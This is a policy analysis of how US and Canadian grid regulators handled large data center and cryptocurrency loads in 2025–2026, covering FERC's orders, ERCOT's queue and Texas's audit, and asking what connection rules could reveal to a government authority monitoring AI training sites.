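On 18 June 2026, FERC issued separate orders to six grid operators. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) lists them as PJM, SPP, the Midcontinent operator MISO, and the operators for California, New York and New England. The orders did not go to ERCOT or to utilities in regions without a grid operator.

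Each operator had to defend its existing rules or explain how it would change them. In the order to PJM, FERC provisionally found that PJM's rules appeared unjust and unreasonable because they were unclear about how PJM and its utilities study large loads. At the time, customers in PJM applied to their local utility, and each utility ran its own studies and set its own requirements.

FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kilovolts, though each operator could adapt the definition. The definition excluded co-location arrangements, in which a site shares a power plant's connection to the grid. FERC was dealing with co-location in PJM separately.

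For a gigawatt site, the word "new" matters more than the size threshold, because AI companies often build their largest sites in phases. ERCOT and SPP explicitly include expansions of existing sites, but FERC's definition does not. If a grid operator copied FERC's definition word for word, it might be unclear whether a later phase counted.

The order also asks PJM to consider several requirements that would improve the record:

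- a non-refundable fee, and commitments that grow as the project advances
- data on the site's characteristics, and disclosure of similar requests (FERC noted that ERCOT had proposed the same)
- a study that takes no more than 60 to 90 days
- hourly forecasts and live measurements once the site is running.

All of this information would go to PJM or the utilities rather than to FERC.

The Federal Power Act leaves retail sales to the states, so FERC had to explain why it could act. It reasoned that someone has to transmit the power to a large site, and that the utility or grid operator must first study whether the lines can carry it. The study determines which lines and substations need upgrading, and the cost of the upgrades goes into transmission rates, which FERC regulates. Since the study directly affects those rates, FERC concluded that it alone may decide whether the study process is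 fair and reasonable.

This is a narrower claim than authority over the data center. FERC left retail sales and siting to the states and deferred other questions about its authority. On this reasoning, FERC has a good case for demanding whatever engineers need for a study, such as peak demand, timing and the size of power swings. It would find it harder to justify asking who is training what, unless the answer affected the grid.

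### The November replies

FERC gave the grid operators 60 days to reply but let them request a pause of up to 90 more. According to ISO Newswire's *ISO-NE provides update on compliance with FERC large loads order*, New England's operator planned to request one, which would move its deadline to 16 November. Most of the replies arrived around that date. Patel (2026) counted five on 19 November in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, but Gayed (2026) reported in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* that all six had filed by then.

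New England's proposal follows FERC's outline fairly closely. It would take effect on 1 June 2027 and apply to sites of 50 MW or more that connect above 60 kilovolts, which would pay a $50,000 fee and a $150,000 study deposit (Headwaters Wire, *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers*, 2026). Rules on how large customers should help secure enough generation are to follow in 2027. The region has time to write them because data centers have not yet arrived there at scale, according to ISO New England's *Large Loads Integration Key Project*.

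PJM went further and proposed to study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). MISO had planned a similar process in July, to study large loads alongside the generation meant to serve them (Climate Solutions Law, 2026).

The engineering case for a joint study is that a power plant near a new site can reduce the need for new lines. But a year-long study would take at least four times as long as FERC had in mind. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, objects that it would delay both new power plants and new customers. Miller works for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which has an interest in faster connections, but the delay would be real. For an AI authority, however, a year-long review with one list of projects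 would be more useful than a 60-day study that begins shortly before a site opens.

PJM's plan was still a proposal at the start of December. FERC had rejected most of another PJM plan in October, partly because it intruded on the states' authority, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

### Who may see the file

ERCOT treats customer-specific information that utilities submit under Section 9 as "Protected Information", its category for confidential material. It discusses projects with the utilities through an email list open only to ERCOT and utility staff. When a developer tells a utility about a similar request elsewhere in Texas, the utility may share that disclosure only with ERCOT and the state utility commission. The developer may leave out competitively sensitive details at first, but ERCOT can demand them later if it needs them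 for a study.

Outsiders can still learn something about planned sites from transmission plans. ERCOT presents its study methods to a planning group for comment, and later sends the group a plan with the new lines and substations it recommends. In PJM, according to FERC, utilities must put many of the local transmission projects that serve new customers through a review in which others can comment. A large new substation in an area with little industry strongly suggests that someone plans a very large site nearby, but it doesn't show who is planning the site or why.

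Confidentiality also restricts what other parts of government can see. Section 9 gives the Texas utility commission a way to get some of the information, but it has no procedure for passing a project's file to a federal AI agency or to the state's environmental regulators. An agency would need separate legal authority or the developer's consent to get the file.

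## Speculative requests and how regulators check them

Even with access to every file in ERCOT's queue, an official would struggle to tell which sites developers will build. By August 2026 the queue held requests for about 474 GW, more than five times ERCOT's record peak demand. Nobody could supply that much power within a few years, so many of the requests must be wrong about the site's size, its timing or whether it will exist. Since 2025 Texas has tried to separate the serious requests from the rest, first with deposits and paperwork and then with an audit that the governor ordered.

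### How the queue outgrew the grid

Demand on ERCOT's grid peaked at 85,508 MW in August 2023, still the record in June 2026 according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. The table compares the queue with that peak.

| Date | Requests in ERCOT's queue | Multiple of the 2023 peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2024 | about 60 GW | 0.7 |
| October 2025 | over 200 GW | over 2.3 |
| Late 2025 | 226 GW | 2.6 |
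| April 2026 | about 410 GW | 4.8 |
| June 2026 | over 438 GW | 5.1 |
| August 2026 | about 474 GW | 5.5 |

The 2024 figure is an estimate based on Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Pablo Vegas (2026), ERCOT's chief executive, gave the April figure to a state Senate committee in *ERCOT Update* and said data centers made up about 87 percent of it. The June figure comes from Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. ERCOT's own counts are not fully consistent, as its monthly report for April listed 445.8 GW, more than the total it gave in June.

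The number of projects also grew. ABC13 reports that ERCOT designed its old process for a queue of 40 to 50 projects and received 225 new requests in 2025. By August 2026, about 1,800 projects were waiting, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

ERCOT has to decide how many lines to build, so it cannot ignore these numbers. Its preliminary forecast in April 2026 put peak demand at 367,790 MW in 2032, more than four times the 2023 record, with large loads accounting for over 250,000 MW. If utilities built for such a forecast and the data centers never came, other customers could have to pay for the unused lines.

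Most of the requests were at a very early stage. Data Center Frontier breaks down the 445.8 GW in the April report as follows:

- 321 GW had no studies on file with ERCOT
- 93.7 GW was under ERCOT's review
- 22 GW had met the study requirements
- 3.2 GW had approval to energize but was not yet running
- 5.9 GW was drawing power.

Only 1.3 percent of the requested power was therefore in use, but most of the queue was less than a year old and a site takes longer than that to build, so this figure doesn't show how many requests fail. Measuring that would require taking all the projects due to start by a certain date and counting how many did. ERCOT considered using such a "realization rate" for computing sites to adjust its forecast, but decided instead to rely on projects that qualified for Batch Zero, its new group study.

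### Why developers ask for power they may not use

ERCOT counts a project toward its total before anyone has studied it, so a developer can join the queue early and cheaply. A place in the queue may later be worth a great deal, because a site with a firm date for power is easier to sell or rent to an AI company. It therefore makes sense for a developer to request a connection even if it has no tenant and doubts it will find one.

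Applying in several places is sensible too. Suppose a developer wants to build a 1 GW data center and thinks that each of five utilities has a 10 percent chance of offering power soon enough. Applying to all five instead of one raises the chance of at least one timely offer from 10 percent to about 41 percent, if the outcomes are independent. The five requests add 5 GW to the queues for a project that will use 1 GW at most. Energy Central attributes many of the "phantom" requests in Texas to large cloud companies that were considering multiple sites.

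Competition between developers also inflates the total. If an AI company is looking for a single 1 GW site and six developers each prepare one, hoping to win the contract, the queue contains 6 GW of requests for 1 GW of demand. None of the developers has duplicated a request or told the utility anything false, and each may intend to build. But at least five will have to find another customer or give up.

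Inflated queues would be less of a problem for an AI authority than for a grid planner, because the authority mainly needs to avoid missing a site, whereas the planner needs to know how many megawatts of demand will actually connect. ERCOT's October 2025 queue included 80 projects of more than 1 GW. That is far too many to treat as a forecast, but a small office could call every developer. The harder problem is that a developer without a tenant cannot tell the office who will use the chips.

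### What fees, deposits and contracts prove

Texas Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, requires applicants for new loads of 75 MW or more to pay a study fee of at least $100,000, show site control, make a financial commitment, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. The Public Utility Commission of Texas sets the detailed standards in Rule 25.194. The utility AEP Texas, for example, requires proof of financial capability, upfront payment for construction, a fee for ERCOT's study, site control, and disclosure of planned power sources and overlapping requests, according to Data Center Frontier.

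Paying a study fee shows little more than that the applicant can afford a study. At the legal minimum, an applicant requesting a gigawatt pays $100,000, or $100 per megawatt. A flat fee also gives applicants no reason to ask for less, since a 1,000 MW request costs the same as one for 100 MW.

A deposit that rises with the size of the request gives developers a reason not to ask for more than they need. Batch Zero requires $50,000 per megawatt, which Jessie Horn, a lawyer for the Texas commission, described to Inside Climate News as an incentive to ask for the right amount. A developer who needs 600 MW but requests 1,000 MW must deposit an extra $20 million.

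The $50 million deposit for a gigawatt would deter a land speculator with little money. It would deter a large technology company less, since Epoch AI's estimate for the Abilene site is $32 billion, about 640 times as much. The deposit is also a weaker deterrent if the developer gets it back after withdrawing. If it is refundable and the developer covers it with a bank's letter of credit at 2 percent a year, holding a place for a gigawatt costs only $1 million a year.

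Site control proves that the developer has dealt with the owner of a particular piece of land. That helps an AI authority, because it ties the request to a place that someone can visit or photograph. Site control is much weaker evidence that anyone will build there. The less advanced projects in Batch Zero, for example, could qualify with an option to buy or lease, which doesn't oblige the developer to do either.

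Requiring developers to disclose similar requests reduces double counting of a single developer's project, but only within one state. A company choosing between Texas and Ohio does not have to tell Texas about the Ohio request. In its June 2026 order, FERC asks PJM to consider a similar disclosure rule, but duplicates across the Texas and PJM lists would still be missed unless someone compared them. The six competing developers in the example above would have nothing to disclose.

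A minimum-payment contract is a stronger test because the customer owes money for years, even for power it does not use. In July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved the best-known example for AEP Ohio, a utility that serves many data centers around Columbus. New data centers above 25 MW must pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted power for up to 12 years, including a start-up period of up to four years. They must also show that they can afford these payments, and they must pay an exit fee if they cancel. A site that contracts for 1,000 MW and uses only 500 MW would still pay for 850 MW after the start-up period.

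AEP Ohio's data center requests fell within a few months from about 30 GW before the tariff to about 13 GW after it, which suggests that many applicants did not expect to use the power they had asked for. But some of the developers behind the missing 17 GW may have moved to another utility or decided to generate their own power, and companies may not build all of the remaining 13 GW.

AEP Texas had 41 GW of load additions under contract through 2030 that met the requirements of Senate Bill 6, and 88 percent of that load was data centers, including sites that mine cryptocurrency. The 41 GW equals nearly half of ERCOT's 2023 peak demand. The parent company, American Electric Power, warns that the timing depends on whether resources are available, so even a signed contract does not reliably indicate when a site will start.

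ERCOT excluded more than half of the projects it considered for Batch Zero, mostly because their studies weren't far enough along. As of 28 July, ERCOT (2026) had found about 205 GW eligible based on existing studies. It excluded 315 projects that had no qualifying study and another 47 whose developers had not supplied the required computer model.

This test measures readiness, so it may exclude some real projects. A company that decided in May 2026 to build a gigawatt site would have had almost no chance of completing a study by July. Stronger proof generally comes later, so an authority that waited for it would lose much of its warning time. The authority would do better to keep the whole list and give each project more weight as it passes more tests.

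### The survey that most companies ignored

Texas asked data centers for information before it threatened to withhold power. In April 2026 the utility commission, working with the Texas Water Development Board, sent operators a survey about water consumption, cooling, electricity demand and whether they had their own power source. Inside Climate News reports that most operators ignored it and only 28 companies answered.

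The survey was based on the state's General Appropriations Act, but operators whose data centers were already running had electricity whether or not they answered. By August the state still lacked the information, and some legislators were angry. Governor Greg Abbott was also running for reelection in a close race in which data centers had become an issue.

### The audit

On 3 August Abbott (2026) wrote to the heads of the utility commission and ERCOT and ordered a "comprehensive verification and audit" of every data center in ERCOT's interconnection process. No more data centers could move forward until it was done. Abbott said the audit was necessary because some companies had failed to answer the survey.

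The governor told the two bodies to obtain the following from each project:

- its tax breaks, grants and other public money, whether received or expected
- its expected annual and peak electricity use, and any plans for on-site power
- its expected annual and peak water use, where the water would come from, and the type of cooling
- what it would do about noise, light, traffic and other effects on its neighbors
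- who owned the project and who held controlling interests in it.

Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT to deny connection to any project that failed to comply. Losing a connection is a much heavier penalty than the fine of up to $10,000 in the federal government's 2024 proposal to require reports on computing clusters.

The demand for ownership information is the most interesting item for an AI authority, but it is vague. The law firm Gibson Dunn notes in *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that Abbott did not specify how much detail about corporate structure companies had to give. The owner may also be only a landlord. The governor's list does not include the number of chips or whether the site will train AI models.

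ERCOT divided the work into two reviews, which it described to the commission on 20 August. The first checks whether the large loads in Batch Zero that are not yet running meet the conditions for inclusion. Pillsbury puts this group at 250 to 300 projects totaling roughly 200 GW. The second, a "community impact review", covers data centers and cryptocurrency sites of 25 MW or more that have yet to start.

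The community review includes smaller sites because ERCOT normally has little to do with those below 75 MW. ERCOT's April records listed 157 data centers and cryptocurrency sites between 25 and 75 MW, with a total demand of about 8,800 MW, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026). Natalie Weber (2026) reported in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* that the same number of sites was due to receive the survey.

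The community review was the main addition. Chad Seely, ERCOT's general counsel, said that ERCOT had already planned a similar eligibility check for later in the Batch Zero study and was now doing it earlier at the governor's request.

### What ERCOT asked developers to prove

Many developers had entered Batch Zero based on sworn statements, and in the audit ERCOT could ask for the evidence supporting them. The table gives examples from the plan that ERCOT (2026) presented to the commission. The requirements depend on how a project entered Batch Zero, so no single project has to meet all of them.

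| What the developer claimed | What ERCOT already had | What else it might ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control of the land | Deed, lease, purchase agreement or option | Site design |
| Slow-to-arrive equipment is on order | Sworn statement | Purchase orders and delivery schedules |
| Someone will use the power | Sworn statement | Retail power agreement, or a binding contract with the customer |
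| The site has its discretionary approvals | Sworn statement | Permits and resolutions |
| A builder is under contract | Sworn statement | The contract |
| The deposit is in place | Confirmation from the utility | Letter of credit or bank statement |
| A related company meets a requirement | Signed form | Organizational chart and ownership documents |

The contract with the customer would be the most valuable of these documents to an AI authority. The purchase orders would be less useful than they sound, because the equipment takes 18 months or more to arrive and may well be transformers and switchgear rather than chips.

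ERCOT also planned to inspect some of the more advanced sites, those that wanted first power before April 2027. An inspector can confirm that a building exists and estimate how close it is to completion. But this check comes too late for early warning, because by then the developer has spent most of the construction money and the building is visible in satellite images.

ERCOT told developers that it would give them a chance to explain inconsistencies, then disqualify any project that failed the eligibility check or didn't respond. Gibson Dunn adds that a statement false "in any material respect" would also make a project ineligible. The developer of a disqualified project would have to wait for a later study, and ERCOT hopes to begin the next one around June 2027.

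The consequences of ignoring the community review are less clear. In his letter, Abbott threatened every project that did not cooperate, but ERCOT said only that a confidential version of its report would name those that did not respond. Sites below 75 MW are not part of Batch Zero, so they cannot be disqualified from it, and they could keep connecting during the audit.

### What the audit did to the timetable

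ERCOT had been due to tell developers by 7 August how it had classified their projects. On the day of Abbott's letter, it stopped the Batch Zero study and said it would miss that date. The commission approved the delay on 20 August. On 3 September, ERCOT sent utilities classifications subject to the outcome of the audit, as it announced in *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026).

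Seventeen data centers and cryptocurrency sites, with an eventual demand of 6,608 MW, had passed all of ERCOT's steps except the final approval to energize, and they had to wait as well. Other large loads, such as factories, could still get that approval.

Seely told the commission in August that ERCOT would also miss the 9 April 2027 deadline for the study itself and did not yet have a new one. Developers will therefore learn later than planned how much power they can have and when. ERCOT's long-term demand forecast is late too, because ERCOT wanted to wait for verified projects before completing it.

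*Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost them up to $15 billion, or about $300 million per gigawatt. The estimate is rough because it dates from the first week of the pause, before ERCOT had set a schedule. Still, even a tenth of that cost would give a developer a strong reason to fill in a questionnaire.

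ERCOT began sending out its questions in September. It published the questions for the community review on 18 September, as Weber (2026) reported in *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*. It was still revising one of its eligibility questionnaires in mid-October, according to its *Large Load Integration* page.

ERCOT planned to file both reports on 10 December, a week before a commission meeting. They were not yet out on 7 December, when The Dallas Focal's *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026) reported that ERCOT was expected to publish its findings later that week.

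### How the industry responded

The Texas Tribune found that within two weeks at least 43 companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, had issued public statements supporting the audit. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, wrote to Governor Abbott that it shared his commitments on household bills, the grid and water.

Jim Henson, who directs the Texas Politics Project, called the exchange "performative". Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, argued that if the companies welcomed the rules, the rules must suit them. Michael Jewell, a lawyer who has represented large industrial companies, said the companies expected to comply because public opposition had already pushed them to work on many of these issues.

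Hinojosa has a point about who benefits, but the audit can still be useful. Pillsbury notes that well-funded projects may gain if the audit removes speculative requests. A company with land, money and a customer wants rivals that lack these to leave the queue, because that frees room on the grid. The same self-interest could help an AI authority, since the firms most likely to build very large training sites would have a reason to support checks on everyone's claims.

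### Does tying disclosure to connection work?

Texas's survey and audit suggest that companies disclose more when they need something from the government. Most operators ignored the spring survey. In the summer audit, Texas asked for much of the same information, plus more sensitive facts such as ownership, and dozens of companies promised to cooperate. The obvious difference is that this time they stood to lose their grid connection.

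But the survey and the audit differed in other ways too. Two state agencies sent the survey, which attracted little attention, while the governor announced the audit in the middle of an election campaign. A company might have ignored the agencies but answered the governor even without the threat. The survey also went to operators, many of whose sites were already running, whereas the audit covered developers who had recently prepared long applications and already had most of the answers.

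The results also can't be compared yet. For the survey, we know how many companies answered but not how many received it. For the audit, we have only public statements, and the 43 supportive companies could still leave questions blank. Many of the developers behind the roughly 300 projects in Batch Zero made no statement.

Even a perfect response rate would not prove that the answers were true. An applicant risks losing its connection if it doesn't answer, which ERCOT can easily detect, but a false answer carries that risk only if someone discovers it is false. ERCOT can check a claim about land against a deed, but a forecast of water use or a promise about noise is harder to verify. Seely said ERCOT was working with a consultant on how to verify some of the community answers.

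The threat also weakens once a site has power. ERCOT can refuse to energize a new data center at little risk to anyone else, but cutting off one that is already serving customers would be much more drastic. A government that relies on grid connection to obtain information therefore has to ask for it before the site is energized, and needs another penalty for failing to report later changes, such as a new tenant or a switch to training. Developers who build their own power plants may avoid the threat entirely.

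ERCOT's reports could provide a better comparison than the one between spring and summer. Data centers of 25 to 75 MW received the community questions at about the same time as the larger ones, in the same political climate, but could keep connecting while the larger ones waited. A much higher response rate among the larger sites would be good evidence that the pause led them to answer, although larger sites also tend to have bigger companies behind them. If the rates were similar, the governor's attention may have mattered more than the power connection.

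## Rules that depend on what the electricity is for

In its 2026 audit, Texas threatened to withhold power from developers who would not answer its questions. A government worried about AI might go further and act on the answers, for example by refusing power to an AI training site while connecting a steel mill of the same size. That would be an end-use rule, which treats electricity users differently because of what the power is for. An American utility would have great trouble defending such a refusal on its own authority. Legislatures have more freedom, and several governments have imposed such rules on cryptocurrency miners, who also run warehouses full of computers around the clock.

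### The duty to serve and undue discrimination

A utility with the exclusive right to sell electricity in an area traditionally accepts a duty to serve in return. It must supply anyone there who meets its terms and pays its regulated rates. Without that duty, a utility could shut down a business it disliked, since the business has no other supplier. The utility can still make a gigawatt customer wait for new lines and pay for them, but it can't refuse service because it disapproves of the customer's product.

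It is less clear whether a regional grid operator may refuse a customer when power is short. PJM's independent market monitor, an outside firm that watches PJM's markets for abuses, asked FERC to rule that PJM may add large new data centers only when it has enough lines and power plants to serve them reliably. NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026) reports that FERC unanimously denied the complaint. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026) explains that the monitor had not shown that PJM would break any law or rule without the authority to reject such customers. Because FERC denied the complaint for lack of proof, its ruling does not establish that PJM must connect everyone.

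The second obstacle is the ban on undue discrimination. Section 205 of the Federal Power Act forbids FERC-regulated utilities from giving any customer an undue preference or disadvantage, or maintaining unreasonable differences in rates or service between customer classes. State laws generally apply a similar ban to retail service.

The rule bars only "undue" discrimination. Charging factories less per kilowatt-hour than homes is accepted because it costs less to deliver power in bulk at high voltage. Regulators ask whether two customers differ in a way that matters to the service, usually in what it costs to provide or how it affects the grid. In *Alabama Electric Cooperative v. FERC* (1982), a federal appeals court held that charging the same rate to customers who cost different amounts to serve may also be discriminatory.

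Suppose a utility requires a 500 MW AI site to install batteries to smooth its demand but does not require the same of a 500 MW steel mill. If the AI site's demand jumps by hundreds of megawatts within seconds and the mill's is steady, the utility has a good case. But mills that melt scrap in electric arc furnaces also have large, rapid swings in demand. If the mill is one of these, a rule that named only AI would be hard to defend, and a limit on swings for every large customer would be much easier to defend. A utility that refused the AI site because the resulting model might be dangerous could not make this kind of argument, because the danger does not affect the cost of delivering electricity.

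Regulators accept classes based on an industry when the industry is a proxy for a cost or a risk. AEP Ohio's tariff requires long minimum-payment contracts and applies to data centers by name, because the utility feared building lines for customers who might never use them. In Washington State, Grant County's public utility district created a separate rate class in 2018 for "evolving industries", mainly cryptocurrency miners. It defined the class by risks, such as the chance that a business would fail or be shut down by new regulation. Miners sued and lost, in federal district court in 2020 and on appeal in 2021.

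Federal reliability rules may soon include a similar category. In July 2026 FERC directed NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, to address the risks of connecting "computational loads". In October NERC asked FERC to approve two new types of registered company, the owners and the operators of such loads, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*. Computing was singled out because of its electrical behavior, so nobody had to decide whether it is good or bad for society.

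### FERC's October 2026 decision on PJM

PJM tested the limits of both rules in 2026, when it was running short of power plants. In its capacity auction, PJM pays generators in advance to be available. The auction held in July for the 2028/29 delivery year ended 6,831 MW short of what PJM needed for reliability, according to *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026), a newsletter for investors.

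On 13 August PJM filed a plan to make new large customers bear more of the shortage. It had several parts:

- A "large load" would be a customer of 50 MW or more, and PJM would keep a registry of them.
- From June 2027, new large loads that came without new generating capacity of their own would be the first to lose power in a shortage. PJM called this the Interim Resource Adequacy Service.
- A large load could avoid that position by arranging its own new supply, under rules called Bring Your Own New Capacity.
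- Starting with the 2029/30 auction, PJM would stop buying capacity for the customers in the first-to-be-cut group.

The plan's terms did not mention AI or data centers, and a new 60 MW steel mill would have faced the same ones. In practice, the plan was mostly about data centers. PJM forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030 and attributes 30 GW of that growth to data centers, as FERC noted in June.

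FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October, partly because it covered matters that belong to the states. FERC wrote that several provisions appeared to place obligations directly on new large loads, which are mostly retail customers. In a passage quoted by Gayed, FERC wrote that PJM would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". The Federal Power Act leaves retail sales "to the states alone", according to the extract in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). The law firm Day Pitney says the states alone set the terms of retail sales, design retail rates and award retail franchises.

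FERC's other ground was discrimination. Troutman Energy Report explains that, for the provisions FERC did not find outside its authority, it found that PJM had not shown them to be just, reasonable and free of undue discrimination. That is weaker than finding the plan discriminatory, and Howland likewise reports only that it "may be". Under the plan, a data center that connected in 2027 could lose power before an identical one that connected in 2025, although both would put the same strain on the grid during a shortage. PJM could argue that the newer site caused the shortage by connecting when there was no spare capacity, but the older site also needs capacity every year, and the shortfall comes from all customers' combined demand.

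In both PJM cases, the party with the burden of proof failed to meet it. The market monitor had to show that PJM's existing rules were unlawful, and PJM had to show that its new rules were lawful. Anyone who proposes to treat AI sites differently in a federal tariff would bear the same burden as PJM, and would need evidence about cost or reliability to justify each difference.

FERC did accept the 50 MW definition and the registry, which took effect on 12 October. Its order thus let PJM identify large customers but not decide which of them would lose power. PJM may file a revised plan. According to Howland, the filings that grid operators made in November contain other rules requiring large customers to supply their own capacity.

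The October order left states free to do what PJM could not. A state legislature can change utilities' duty to serve retail customers, and American courts usually uphold an economic distinction in a statute if there is any rational reason for it. In Canada, where provinces regulate electricity and own some of the largest utilities, two provincial governments have already rationed power according to what it would be used for.

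### Québec: a quota, then case-by-case approval

Cheap hydroelectric power attracted cryptocurrency miners to Québec in 2017 and 2018. They asked Hydro-Québec, the provincially owned utility, for thousands of megawatts, more than it could soon supply. The government told the utility to stop processing the requests, and the province's energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, considered what should replace the utility's ordinary duty to serve.

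In April 2019 the Régie created a separate class for "cryptographic use applied to blockchains". The class covered computers that validate and secure a blockchain, the shared record of transactions behind a cryptocurrency. The special rate applied from 50 kilowatts, so even a room of mining machines could fall under it. The Régie set aside 300 MW for new projects, in addition to 158 MW that Hydro-Québec had already committed and 210 MW on municipal networks. Miners had to compete for a share on criteria such as jobs, investment and the reuse of waste heat, and the winners had to cut their demand for up to 300 hours a year when the grid was strained. To discourage miners from declaring a different use, the Régie had set a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour for unauthorized mining, several times the usual industrial rate.

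In late 2022, about 270 MW of the miners' 300 MW quota remained. Hydro-Québec by then expected to need the power for other customers and asked to stop allocating the remainder.

By then the province was running short of surplus power for every industry, and in February 2023 it passed a law that relied much less on definitions. Hydro-Québec had needed government approval to supply a new load of 50 MW or more. The law lowered that threshold to 5 MW for every industry. The minister weighs the grid's capacity to supply a project against the project's economic, social and environmental effects. In November 2023 the government granted 956 MW to 11 projects, a small part of what companies had requested.

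The 2023 law is the more interesting of the two for an AI authority because an applicant cannot avoid it by calling a mining site a data center, or an AI site a research laboratory. Whether a project must apply depends only on megawatts. The minister considers purpose later, when comparing projects. But this leaves a lot to the minister's judgment, and a rejected company may find it hard to tell whether the reason was its purpose, its location or its politics.

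### British Columbia: suspension, lawsuit and an allocation for AI

In December 2022, British Columbia's cabinet issued a direction to the province's utilities commission under the Utilities Commission Act. The commission then relieved BC Hydro, the provincial utility, of its obligation to connect new cryptocurrency miners for 18 months. The suspension stopped 21 projects that had requested 1,403 MW in total, but it did not cut off mines that were already running.

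Conifex, a forestry company that had planned cryptocurrency-mining sites in the north of the province, challenged the cabinet's order. BC Hydro's chief executive told the court that the sites would use 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year, an average of about 285 MW. Conifex argued that the order was unduly discriminatory because the utility still had to serve other customers with similar demand.

In February 2024 the Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's trial court, ruled that the suspension was reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. The government had argued that miners use a lot of power and create few jobs, and that the province needed the electricity for homes, vehicles and other industries. The Court of Appeal dismissed Conifex's appeal in 2025.

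The ruling shows that a government can treat two users differently even if they place the same demands on the grid. But the courts were reviewing a political decision that the cabinet made under a statute allowing it to direct the regulator. They had to decide whether the decision was reasonable, not whether it was the best one or whether BC Hydro could have made it alone. An American utility or grid operator could not expect the same deference.

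British Columbia extended the suspension in 2024, and in October 2025 it introduced legislation to make the ban on new cryptocurrency mining connections permanent. Under the same package, AI sites and other data centers would compete for a limited amount of power instead of being connected in the order they applied. The initial limits were 300 MW for AI and 100 MW for other data centers every two years. The province launched the first competition in early 2026. Factories, mines and natural gas projects did not have to take part.

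Of these cases, this one comes closest to rationing electricity for AI. The motives were the shortage of power and the benefits to the province, not the risks of advanced models. The size of the allocation matters more to a gigawatt developer than any question on the form. One gigawatt would use up more than three rounds of the AI allocation, so nobody could quickly build a site of that size through this process.

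The split also requires the province to distinguish AI from other computing. Cryptocurrency mining was fairly easy to distinguish because it uses specialized chips that are useless for almost anything else. AI is harder because its chips can also run scientific simulations, and most large data centers now do some AI work.

### Texas and New York: registration and air permits

Texas Senate Bill 1929, which took effect in September 2023, requires large cryptocurrency mines in the ERCOT region to register with the Public Utility Commission. A mine is, roughly, a facility that uses electronic equipment to add virtual currency transactions to a shared ledger. The requirement applies to mines above 75 MW that could interrupt a substantial part of their demand. Texas wanted to know where the mines were and did not try to limit them.

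The commission adopted its detailed rule in November 2024 and gave existing mines until February 2025 to register. Owners must report each site's location, ownership and electricity demand, and renew the registration every year. A mine that doesn't register risks a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation per day, or about $9 million over a year.

The register is nearly useless as an early warning, because a new mine need not register until one working day after it connects. It could also lose track of sites that switch to AI. In 2024 the mining company Core Scientific began converting its site in Denton, Texas, to host AI computing. A site that completes such a conversion no longer fits the register's narrow definition of a mine, so it could leave the register just as it becomes relevant to an AI authority, even though its power connection may stay the same.

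New York regulated cryptocurrency mining through air pollution permits. Some miners there had taken over old fossil-fuel power plants and used the electricity on site. In November 2022, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that barred the state's environmental department for two years from issuing new air permits to such plants if they supplied mining that used "proof of work", the energy-intensive method behind Bitcoin. The department also could not renew a permit if the plant would use more electricity for mining. The law had no minimum size in megawatts. It did not apply to miners who bought power from the grid or to permit applications filed before it took effect.

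Greenidge, which mines Bitcoin at a gas-fired plant on Seneca Lake, was the best-known company of this kind, but its dispute arose under another law. The department refused to renew its permit in June 2022, five months before the moratorium, because the plant's emissions conflicted with the state's climate law. In November 2024 a state judge ruled that the department could refuse a permit on that ground but had not properly considered whether the plant was justified, and sent the case back. The two sides settled a year later, agreeing on a new permit that requires lower emissions. Greenidge kept mining during the dispute. The moratorium expired after two years, but the climate law still applies to a plant's emissions, whatever the electricity is for.

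### A class based only on size

The Northwest Power Act of 1980 identifies large new facilities by how much electricity they add to demand, without defining any industry. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, sells cheap power from dams in the Pacific Northwest to local public utilities. Congress feared that a few huge new factories would use up this supply, so it created a category called the "new large single load" for any new or expanded facility that increases a utility's needs by 10 average megawatts or more within 12 months. Bonneville must charge a separate rate for power serving these loads, based on the cost of newer and usually more expensive sources.

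An average megawatt is one megawatt used continuously for a year, so the limit equals 87,600 megawatt-hours a year. A gigawatt AI site running at 60 to 80 percent of its capacity would use 60 to 80 times that much. The law has applied to data centers without amendment, though Congress wrote it before anyone had built one of this size.

A customer can stay out of the class by growing slowly, for instance by adding 9 average megawatts a year. That loophole is useful to a mid-sized data center but not to a gigawatt developer, who would need more than 65 years to reach even 600 average megawatts at that rate. Classes based only on size are therefore good for identifying the largest sites, but not for determining which of them will train AI models.

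### Asking about purpose and rationing by it

A government can combine the two approaches by requiring every customer above a certain size to say what its electricity is for. ERCOT already asks applicants for the type of load in its survey. A steel mill and an AI site fill in the same form, and if their answers don't affect the service they get or the price they pay, neither has much ground to complain of discrimination. A form for AI companies alone would need more justification, though still less than refusing to connect them.

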